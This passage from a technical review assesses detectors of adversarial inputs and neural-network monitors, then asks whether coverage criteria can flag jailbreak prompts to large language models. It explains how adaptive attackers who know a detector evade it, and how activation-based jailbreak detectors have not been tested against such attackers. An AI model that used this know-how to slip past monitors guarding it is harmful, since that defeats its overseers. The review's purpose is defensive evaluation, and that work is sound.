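A larger share of alarms is correct if ordinary mistakes count as adversarial. The CIFAR10 network misclassifies about 950 of 10,000 test images. If the detector catches 90.6% of these, it raises about 861 correct alarms and 2,353 false ones, so 27% of its alarms are correct even without an attack. An operator who wants to know when the network is likely to be wrong might accept that rate, but one looking for attackers would have to sort through thousands of ordinary images.

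Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more adversarial samples and needs more mutants. Wang and colleagues advise keeping the threshold low where safety matters most. This makes sense if a false alarm has only minor consequences, such as a second check by another program, but not if each alarm stops a car.

### The price of hundreds of copies

Making one NAI mutant that met the accuracy limit took about 6 seconds for MNIST and 16 seconds for CIFAR10. A developer can make the mutants in advance, and 500 for CIFAR10 would take a little over two hours. At runtime, the detector needed an average of 69 NAI mutants per CIFAR10 input, at about 0.3 milliseconds each, or roughly 21 milliseconds in total. That is fast enough for many uses, but it takes about 69 times as much computation as running one network once. The mutants can run in parallel, but the system has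 to store them all.

The choice of operator also affects detection time. NS rarely changes labels, so the test needed about 284 mutants per CIFAR10 input, or more than 140 milliseconds, to collect enough evidence.

Mutants from the same operator can also behave very differently. In *MuFF*, 20 mutants that DeepMutation++ made from one MNIST network disagreed on 99.97% of predictions when the operator was NAI, but on only 0.28% when it was GF. An input's LCR may therefore depend heavily on the tool's settings and on which neurons it picks, so developers would need to check that a new set of mutants gives similar alarms.

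### Changing the input instead of the network

The baseline that randomly changes inputs comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018). Their tool, nMutant, makes realistic changes to an image, such as altering the lighting or covering a small rectangle, and measures how often the network's label changes. It applies the same sequential test to altered images instead of altered networks.

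This approach needs only the network's labels, so it works even on a model that the developer can reach only through a remote service. The developer also doesn't have to store extra networks. The explanation for why it works is slightly different. If adversarial samples are rare among the images around them, a random step away from one will usually lead to an image that the network labels correctly.

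nMutant's results varied widely between attacks. In its most sensitive setting, it caught 96.9% of C&W samples on MNIST but only 56.7% on CIFAR10. For FGSM, the figures were 81% and 71.3%. The paper gives an average accuracy of 76.6% for CIFAR10, but this includes the normal images. The adversarial and misclassified groups alone average about 72%.

nMutant cleared about 97% of normal MNIST images and 98% of normal CIFAR10 images, far more than the later detector did. The CIFAR10 result is surprising, because the threshold was again only just above the average for normal images, which the tool put at more than a fifth of all changes. It would be unusual for 98% of images to fall below a limit so close to their own average, and the result needs replication.

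### Smaller and more varied copies

Mutants that keep most of the original network also keep most of its decision boundary, so nearly all of them may give the same wrong label to an adversarial sample that lies well beyond the boundary. Chen, Wang and colleagues addressed both this weakness and the amount of computation required in *GGT* (Graph-Guided Testing) by replacing the mutants with heavily pruned networks.

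The pruning method divides each layer into 64 groups of neurons and draws a random graph with 64 nodes, one for each group. A group receives signals only from the groups that the graph connects to it. If every node has three links, each group keeps only 3 of its 64 possible connections, which removes about 95% of the weights. Retraining then restores most of the lost accuracy. The CIFAR10 network was 93.0% accurate, and its pruned versions were at least 85.3% accurate.

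The detector calculates LCR and applies the same sequential test. Chen and colleagues compared it with the mutation detector on CIFAR10 and SVHN, allowing each method at most 100 networks per input:

| | CIFAR10, mutants | CIFAR10, pruned | SVHN, mutants | SVHN, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial samples caught | 74.7% | 93.6% | 44.8% | 94.5% |
| Average networks used | 51 | 30 | 77 | 29 |
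| Caught, high-confidence samples only | 58.7% | 94.3% | 32.6% | 91.7% |

Each pruned network needs about 5% of the original's calculations, so running 30 of them takes about as much computation as 1.6 runs of the original, compared with 51 runs for the 51 mutants. But the developer first has to retrain every pruned network.

The limit of 100 networks puts the mutation detector at a disadvantage, because it could originally use up to 500. ROC-AUC is a fairer comparison, since it also accounts for false alarms and does not depend on when the test stops. By that measure, pruning still did better on most attacks. For C&W samples on CIFAR10, it reached 97.3%, against 91.7% for NAI. The gap was smaller for ordinary misclassified images, at 93.9% against 92.4%. GF mutants did slightly better than pruned networks on an attack that altered three pixels.

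In the high-confidence samples, the network assigned the wrong label a probability above 0.9. These samples are a particular concern because an attacker who knows about the detector could produce them on purpose. Pruned networks detected them nearly as often as they detected other samples. When the limit was 20 networks, pruned networks still detected about 61% of the high-confidence samples, while the mutants detected almost none.

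LCR also measures something different when the copies are pruned networks. A mutant differs from the original by a small random edit, but a pruned network has a different structure and has been retrained. Disagreement among pruned networks therefore resembles DeepXplore's differential testing more than a small shift of one boundary. This probably explains why they detect errors far from the original boundary, and it suggests that variety among the copies matters more than their closeness to the original.

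### Looking inside a single network

Other detectors examine the original network's activations instead of running mutated copies. Surprise adequacy, for example, requires only one run of the network, plus comparisons with stored training data. However, the developer has to choose which layer to examine without knowing what attack to expect, and a poor choice can make the detector perform worse than random guessing. LCR doesn't require choosing a layer, but it does require many runs.

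*DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, ICSE 2020) presents a detector that follows an input through several layers. It is based on the idea that a network should become steadily more confident about an input it can handle. The detector attaches small additional models to the network's inner layers, and each one predicts the label from what the network has computed so far. For a normal picture of a cat, the probability of "cat" might rise from 50% to 80% and then 97%. For an input the network cannot handle, the early predictions might be "dog" and "frog" before the last layer predicts "cat".

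DISSECTOR added only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input. Its average AUC was 0.894 for inputs beyond the network's abilities and 0.998 for adversarial inputs, so in this experiment it recognised attacks more easily than rare or confusing natural inputs. An AUC near 1 means that DISSECTOR ranks inputs well, but the number of false alarms still depends on the threshold and on how rare attacks are.

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) combines checks of several layers with density estimates like those used in surprise adequacy. Its tool, SelfChecker, estimates which class an input most resembles at each layer. It raises an alarm if the estimates from most of the selected layers differ from the network's answer, and it can suggest a replacement. In one example, a network labels a 6 as a 1, while the estimates from three layers are 1, 6 and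 6, so a majority vote would raise an alarm and suggest 6.

SelfChecker is designed to detect ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. Across four image datasets, it flagged 60.6% of wrong answers and 2.0% of correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers were wrong, about 61 of its 263 alarms (23%) would be correct. It misses far more errors than the NAI detector but wastes much less of an operator's time on false alarms. The two experiments used different inputs, so they don't show which signal is better, but they show how much a low false alarm rate matters when errors are rare.

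Users may struggle to reproduce these tools' results. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce SelfChecker and the newer tool DeepInfer. Both were difficult to run on their own models and data, and harder to run on each other's. The tools also used the same names for error rates that they calculated differently. Pinconschi and colleagues add that such monitors mainly suit inputs that resemble the training data. They also cite an evaluation that found that building DISSECTOR's additional models was manual and very time-consuming.

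### Warning a driver in time

A monitor for a car has to predict trouble early enough for someone to act. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019), presented at ICSE 2020, describes SelfOracle, a monitor that does not examine the driving network. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. When trained on normal driving, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well but makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones, such as heavy rain at night.

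The monitor works in three steps:

1. It calculates the average squared difference between the pixels of the camera image and the rebuilt image.
2. It averages this error over several recent images, so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm.
3. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

Stocco and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors on normal driving images and choosing the value that only, say, 5% of them should exceed. This lets the developer directly control false alarms in familiar conditions, which a threshold near the average LCR does not allow.

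One study tested three driving models in 72 simulations with changing light, rain, snow and fog. The task was to warn of a crash or a departure from the road at least four seconds ahead. With the best-performing settings, a variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 such events, or 77%. The input check from *DeepRoad*, which compares camera images with a sample of the training data, predicted 33%.

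The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions alongside the 77%, but the detailed results show 4.6% at that setting. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.2%, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the events. In the unfamiliar conditions, the more sensitive setting produced 1,027 false alarms, so only 28% of its alarms came before an actual crash or departure. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable warnings about bad weather that the car happened to drive through safely.

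SelfOracle could still predict events about six seconds ahead with little loss of quality. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be because the weather in their simulator worsened gradually, which gave the monitor an early sign of trouble.

SelfOracle examines only the image, so it can warn about fog that the driving network handles well and miss clear scenes where the network drives badly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) makes this criticism and uses the driving network's own uncertainty instead. SelfOracle may also miss adversarial samples, because a change too small for a person to see would probably have little effect on how well the autoencoder rebuilds the image.

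### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses disagreement among mutants to rank adversarial inputs for testing before release, rather than to raise alarms. The method trains a simpler model to imitate the network, mutates that model, and ranks highest the inputs on which the mutants' answers vary most. This avoids mutating the original network, but the quality of the ranking depends on how well the simpler model imitates it.

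*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) returned to layer-by-layer checks. It assumes that an adversarial change often grows sharply across a few consecutive layers instead of building up evenly. Its detector combines a score for inconsistency between inner layers with a score for how much the output changes when the input does, which is close to nMutant's idea. Like the LCR threshold, the detector can be set up using only normal data, so developers don't have to guess which attacks to prepare for.

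*Efficient Mutation Testing of Quantum Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends mutation testing to models that run on quantum computers, where the existing operators do not directly apply. It mentions detecting adversarial samples as one use of mutation testing for ordinary models.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) aims for guaranteed detection rather than a high average detection rate. It covers patch attacks, in which the attacker can alter only one region of an image. The method creates several mutants of each image and compares the labels the network gives them. Under certain conditions, it can prove that any harmful patch would make some of the labels differ. Earlier proofs of this kind required all of a clean image's mutants to have the same label, but this method also works for some images whose mutants have different labels.

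## Do detectors withstand an attacker who knows them?

The detection rates for mutants, pruned networks and surprise adequacy were measured on fixed attacks designed to fool only the network. An attacker who knows a detector is in place can search for inputs that also evade it.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker knows and is able to do. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use three:

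- A zero-knowledge attacker has the network's weights but does not know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the developers trained it, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to search for an input that the network mislabels and the detector accepts. The threat model limits how much the attacker can change the original input. A common limit for colour images is 8/255 under L∞, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

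Keeping the detector secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of one detector on separate halves of the data and attacked only the first. On MNIST, 84% of the resulting samples also got past the second copy, and 98% did with a higher-confidence attack.

### The record from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker. One of them caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA samples but only 81% of C&W samples, with false alarms on 28% of normal images. All ten failed against a perfect-knowledge attacker. Five did not force the attacker to make larger changes, three forced only slightly larger ones, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

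Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from one machine learning conference, including one detector. They circumvented six completely and one partly. All seven made the network's gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so attacks that follow the gradient failed even though adversarial samples still existed. The two that held up used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and train it to label the attacked images correctly.

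By 2020, the inventors of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, and the inventors of twelve of them confirmed the results. Some defences remained partly effective. One detector's robust accuracy (the share of images on which no attack succeeded) fell from 55% to 37%, while another's fell to 0% and it flagged none of the attack images. Success against the inventors' own adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, because those attacks may have been poor.

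### Testing the attack

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to find out if an attack is strong enough to be informative. They build a network that certainly has adversarial samples and check whether the attack finds them:

1. Take a normal image and make many randomly altered copies, some well within the allowed distance and some exactly at the limit.
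2. Replace the network's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is now an adversarial sample, because the new network labels it differently from the original image.
3. Run the attack on the new network, and repeat the procedure for other images. An attack that succeeds on fewer than 95% of them fails the test.

A random search with about the same number of tries serves as a control. If it does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy.

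Detectors need two versions of this test, and an adequate attack passes both. In the regular version, the detector accepts the copies at the limit, so the attack must find an undetected sample. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial setting. The inverted version therefore uses copies that the detector rejects, and the attack must find a rejected input.

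For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed the test. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 99%, but the attack behind that figure did not account for the detector, and it scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that did account for the detector scored 99% and cut the robust accuracy to below 12%. Passing does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations also passed. In one, the attack worked, but the defence's inventors had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones.

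Researchers can check for some warning signs without a new network. Athalye and colleagues say that an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, and that random search should not find adversarial samples that a gradient-based attack misses. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing on more than MNIST and reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. One detector in their study worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of normal digits are almost always black, and attacks usually changed them.

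### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust at distance e can be turned into a classifier robust at distance e/2, although the classifier may be too slow to run. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, without working out its correct label.

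In the theorem, a detector is a network that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a normal image x at distance e if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every input within e of x. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

The new classifier handles an input z in three steps:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns the detector's label.
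2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within e/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on x at distance e, and an attacker changes x into an input z at most e/2 away. If the detector accepts z, then z's label is correct, because z is within e of x.

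If the detector rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within e/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different input w first. By the triangle inequality, going straight from x to w cannot be longer than going through z, so

distance(x, w) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, w) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e.

The detector accepted w, which lies within e of x, so the label of w is correct too. If e is 8 brightness levels, for example, the attacker can change a colour value by up to 4 and the search can change it by up to 4 more, which keeps the total within the 8 levels that the detector can handle. The argument holds for each image separately, so a detector that is robust on 90% of images gives a classifier that is robust on at least 90% at half the distance.

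Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something like 110, which is not a valid message, and knows that an error has occurred. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects one flipped digit (010 becomes 000) but not two, so the code can detect twice as many errors as it can correct. In Tramèr's construction, normal images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

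The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance e/2, one can build a detector that rejects an input z if any input within e/2 of z gets a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. Suppose this detector accepts an input z that is within e of a normal image x. The midpoint between z and x is within e/2 of both. The classifier gives the midpoint the same label as z, because the detector accepted z, and the correct label for x, because the classifier is robust at x, so the label of z is correct. A midpoint always exists under L₂ and L∞, but not under L₀, since two images that differ in three pixels have no midpoint. The detector rejects any normal image within e/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on normal images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

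### Using the theorem to check published results

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He estimated each detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%, and compared the result with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. One CIFAR10 detector, for L₂ changes of up to 4, had 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors, which leaves 56%. The best classifier's robust accuracy at a distance of 2 was 10%. For another CIFAR10 detector, the estimate was 75%, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

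The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any then known. These results were much more likely overestimates than unnoticed breakthroughs in classification, because most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them.

The theorem leaves open whether a fast detector could exist without an equally fast classifier, because the search in step 2 is infeasible in practice. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷² inputs to consider. A detector could therefore be an advance without yielding a usable classifier. Tramèr doubts that this difference in speed explains the published results. The construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing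 power does. On CIFAR10, current adversarial training methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones, which supports this view but does not prove it.

The theorem also doesn't cover patch attacks, because patch size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but a single patch that covers both is almost as large as the image.

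### Detectors in 2026

Adaptive tests still defeat simple detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four of them directly and compared them with their own method, which trains a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the correct label to images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial samples that each detector accepted, with false alarms on normal images set to about 5%:

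| Detector | CIFAR10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Energy (a score from all the raw outputs) | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Distance from typical activations | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Verifier, L₂ attack | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

All rows but the last use L∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255. Under the adaptive attacks, the four simple detectors had ROC-AUCs below 50% in every case, and mostly below 10%, so they usually scored the adversarial samples as more normal than real images.

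The verifier is a clear improvement, but it still misses more than half of the L∞ attacks, and it misses nearly all L₂ attacks on two of the three datasets. Its resistance comes almost entirely from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, the share of samples the verifier accepted in one CIFAR10 experiment rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

These results fit Tramèr's theorem, since a verifier that recovers the correct label of an attacked image is itself a robust classifier. The best CIFAR10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255, which by the theorem implies a slow detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The verifier did much worse, detecting only about 43% of attacks at 8/255, but it is fast because it needs just one extra run of a network.

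Other researchers now run adaptive tests too. *USAD* (2026) describes an attack with full access to both the classifier and the detector, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an attack that takes the detector into account. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses four such attacks to test whether a detector built for one network can be adapted to another. These examples don't show how common adaptive tests are. The 2020 results are a reason to wait for attacks by people other than the inventors before trusting these detectors.

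### What this means for the software engineering detectors

Wang and colleagues justified their mutation-based detector partly by citing the finding by Athalye's group that most existing defences were ineffective. They followed much of Carlini and Wagner's advice by using a strong attack and two datasets, reporting false alarms and publishing their code. But their main experiments used five fixed attacks, and nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of the detector, so it is unknown how well it resists an attacker who knows how it works.

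The results for surprise adequacy, nMutant and pruned networks also come from fixed attacks. There may be adaptive tests of these methods, but related defences have a poor record:

| Software engineering method | Related defence | Result against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based surprise adequacy | density of activations in the last hidden layer | failed on CIFAR10 even against a zero-knowledge attacker; on MNIST, the attacker needed changes nearly twice as large |
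| Label change rate under mutation | disagreement when the network randomly switches off neurons | the attack succeeded 98% of the time, but needed changes about five times as large on CIFAR10 |
| nMutant | stability of the output under random noise | broken alone, and again in combination with a second check |
| Pruned networks | groups of networks trained to differ from one another | circumvented in 2020 |

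The second row is the most informative for mutation testing. Its detector randomly switches off neurons, which produces slightly damaged copies of a network, much like mutants. Carlini and Wagner found it the hardest to defeat of the ten detectors they tested. An attacker who knew about the mutants would probably also need to make larger changes to the image, but on CIFAR10 the changes that defeated this detector were five times larger and still too small for people to notice.

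Tramèr's check does not flag the mutation-based detector's results as implausibly good. On CIFAR10, the detector's most sensitive version had 26% false alarms, 9.4% missed attacks and 9.5% ordinary errors, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 55%. The FGSM samples in that experiment were limited to a distance of 0.03, or nearly 8/255, and the best classifier at half that distance reached 79%. The comparison is rough because the missed-attack rate is an average over several kinds of attack. Passing the check is also weak evidence that a detector is robust. One of the two detectors that passed Tramèr's check had an estimated robust accuracy of 66% at 8/255, and Tramèr's group had already broken it in 2020.

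*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is an exception among the software engineering detectors because its inventors tested it against adaptive attacks. Two of them also worked on the mutation-based detector. The method measures how much effort it takes to attack an input and flags inputs that are unusually easy to attack. They report that the success rate of adaptive attacks fell to 0% on CIFAR10, but an attack that doesn't work properly also scores 0%. The 2020 detector whose robust accuracy fell to 0% used a similar signal, the number of steps needed to attack an input, though with a different rule. The CIFAR10 result needs confirmation from an independent attack that passes tests like those of Zimmermann's group.

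### Monitoring when nobody is attacking

A detector that fails against an informed attacker may still be useful for catching accidental errors. Errors caused by conditions such as fog are not designed to evade the detector, and Tramèr's theorem does not apply to them because it concerns the worst input within a given distance. Informed attackers evaded detection based on the highest softmax probability at least 97% of the time, yet few methods consistently beat it at finding a network's ordinary mistakes.

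The argument for such monitors has to be that they catch ordinary mistakes and unusual inputs, since success against adversarial samples may not carry over to these. DISSECTOR, for example, was better at recognising attacks than unusual natural inputs. The label change rate also responds to ordinary mistakes, but running dozens of networks per input is hard to justify if one softmax value does nearly as well. Accidental errors also change over time, so a monitor that developers set up on summer driving may fail when it snows.

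Whether there is an adversary depends on the application. A camera that sorts parts in a closed factory probably has none, but a malware scanner always does. An attacker can adapt without knowing the detector's parameters, by altering a rejected file and resubmitting it until the scanner accepts it.

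## Do these methods work on large language models?

A digit classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and an MLP layer, which processes each list separately. After the last block, softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

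A neuron in a large language model has a separate activation for every token. To find out if a neuron is active on the prompt "Name the capital city of France", a tester has to choose one token or average over all of them.

The oracle problem also gets harder. "Paris", "It's Paris" and a paragraph of French history are all acceptable answers to that prompt, so an exact comparison with a stored answer would mark some correct answers as errors. Many studies avoid this by testing for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Such failures are easier to recognise. Other studies give the model a task with a fixed list of answers, such as labelling a review as positive or negative.

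Finally, LLMs are far larger. The digit network described at the start has 89,400 weights, while Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small LLM that researchers often test, has about seven billion.

### Which criteria are still practical?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, presented at ICSE 2025, examined which coverage criteria a tester could still use at this size:

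| Criterion | Practical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, TensorFuzz's coverage | yes | need only the activations on the test suite |
| NLC | yes | but only without the training data as a starting point |
| k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | no | need every neuron's range over all the training data |
| Surprise coverage | no | compares the tests with all the training data |
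| Neuron path and causal coverage | no | rely on analyses designed for small networks |

Storing the hidden states (the activations that pass from block to block) for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, or about 650 megabytes per query. Zhou and colleagues put these queries at 0.0002% of the training data, so storing the hidden states for all of it would take about 2.6 million terabytes. A program that records only each neuron's lowest and highest activation would need much less storage, but it would still have to run the model on all the training data.

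Ren, Song and colleagues nevertheless used k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026). They adapted each model to a narrow task, with training sets of between 25,000 and 4.5 million examples, and presumably measured the neurons' ranges on that data. This makes the criteria practical to compute, but "outside the training range" then means unusual for the task rather than for everything the model has learned from. They also made causal coverage practical by applying it to only three layers.

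### Jailbreak prompts produce unusual activations

Zhou and colleagues started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary instructions and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 more prompts. They used four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights. The average increases in the attention layers were:

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 jailbreak prompts added |
|---|---|---|
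| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz's coverage | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Top-k patterns are useless here because nearly every prompt produces its own pattern, so adding 500 prompts to 1,500 raises the score by a third, whatever the prompts contain. NLC separates jailbreaks from the other prompts well on average, but jailbreaks raised its score by only 5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 109% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues preferred neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage because they were more consistent.

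The difference was clearest at the last token of the prompt and mostly shrank as the model wrote its answer. A detector can therefore raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

Their detector counts the active neurons in the attention layer of each block. A model with 12 blocks gives 12 counts, and a small second network uses them to classify the prompt as ordinary or a jailbreak. They trained this network on 2,500 prompts of each kind. The table shows the percentage of prompts it classified correctly:

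| Test prompts | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same source as in training | 97.0 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Jailbreaks, same source as in training | 91.4 | 97.0 | 99.4 |
| Ordinary, new source (TruthfulQA) | 95.5 | 91.4 | 82.1 |
| GCG jailbreaks | 88.5 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| DeepInception jailbreaks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Masterkey jailbreaks | 99.0 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
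| Average | 95.2 | 93.9 | 91.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 93.61% is the unweighted average of the bottom row, so the 50 prompts in the DeepInception set count as much as the 817 in TruthfulQA. The detector did worst on GCG, a family of attacks that Zhou and colleagues had removed from the training data. It still caught at least 77% of them, so it had learned more than the specific attacks it was trained on.

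False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using the detector. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it wrongly flagged 8.6% of the ordinary questions from the new source. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, it would raise roughly 90 false alarms for every jailbreak it caught. The paper also doesn't test the detector against an attacker who knows about it, and given the record of image detectors, there is little reason to expect it to work in that case.

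### Mistakes barely stand out from noise

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage changes when a model makes mistakes. They used six models, including BERT, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA, the largest of which has seven billion weights. The four classification tasks were sorting news stories, judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The two generation tasks were translation and summarisation.

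They used seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, NLC, NLC+ (the version that ignores decreases) and causal coverage. The first two had three settings each, so there were 11 configurations per model or type of model, or 33 for three.

For the main experiment, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. The noisy copy contained a change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The adversarial copy contained a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". They then added each set of copies to the originals. For GPT-2 and LLaMA, the models most like today's chatbots, average coverage on the classification tasks rose by the following number of percentage points:

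| Criterion | Noisy copies | Adversarial copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Harmless typos account for nearly all of the 22.6-point increase, which would look like strong evidence that coverage detects errors if there were no noisy copies for comparison. Over all 33 configurations, the extra coverage from adversarial copies averaged 0.32% according to the abstract and 0.28% according to the results section, while the changes in the paper's table average about 0.23 points. All three averages are tiny, though the results varied somewhat. Neuron coverage and causal coverage responded more to errors in this group of models, but for BERT and its relatives, neuron coverage rose by 2.4 points with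 noise and 2.6 with errors.

Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. In one test, Ren and colleagues compared a set of real texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts, one larger than the other. Coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, or 44 of 55 with the generation tasks included (the paper prints 56, but its tables list 55). The test relies on the assumption that real texts are more diverse than altered copies, the same assumption that critics disputed for NLC.

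The other test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. Coverage ranked these as expected in 30 of 33 configurations. Most failures in both tests came from NLC and NLC+, or from neuron coverage at thresholds so low that nearly every neuron was already active.

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. Out of 10,000 generated texts, the number that fooled the model was:

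| Guidance | Adversarial texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, which matches the gain of 4.56 percentage points in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches nothing in these results. The gain amounts to 29% more adversarial texts, but neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts. Guidance by all three criteria took about 265 seconds. The paper gives no time for random changes, so a random search that ran equally long might have found just as many.

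### Why both results can be right

Zhou's group compared ordinary instructions with jailbreak prompts, which differ in topic, wording and format. Ren's group compared two altered versions of the same text, which differ mainly in whether the model gets them wrong. Activations can reveal an unusual kind of prompt without showing that the model is about to make a mistake.

Zhou's own results support this explanation. Jailbreak prompts raised coverage in OPT-125M and Pythia-12B even though these models had no safety training and therefore no trained refusals to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prompts' unusual templates and instructions may be the reason.

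*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) in effect reversed the experiment by starting with harmful requests and adding harmless ones. On one collection of prompts, this raised the average of five neuron-level criteria by 21.6%, while adding successful jailbreaks raised it by only 9.6%. On a second collection, harmless prompts raised the average by 43.3%. Coverage therefore seems to rise when a test suite gains the kind of prompt it lacked, whether or not that prompt is harmful. This makes it a reasonable measure of variety, as Ren's group found, but a poor way to tell how dangerous the prompts are.

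Using coverage to choose which prompts to test first has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues gave priority to prompts that raised coverage by more than the average paraphrase did. On three models, this rule correctly sorted 84% to 91% of a set of paraphrases and jailbreaks. But the set contained no harmless prompts on new subjects, which would probably also have received priority.

RACC, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, measures coverage only along directions related to safety. It works in three steps:

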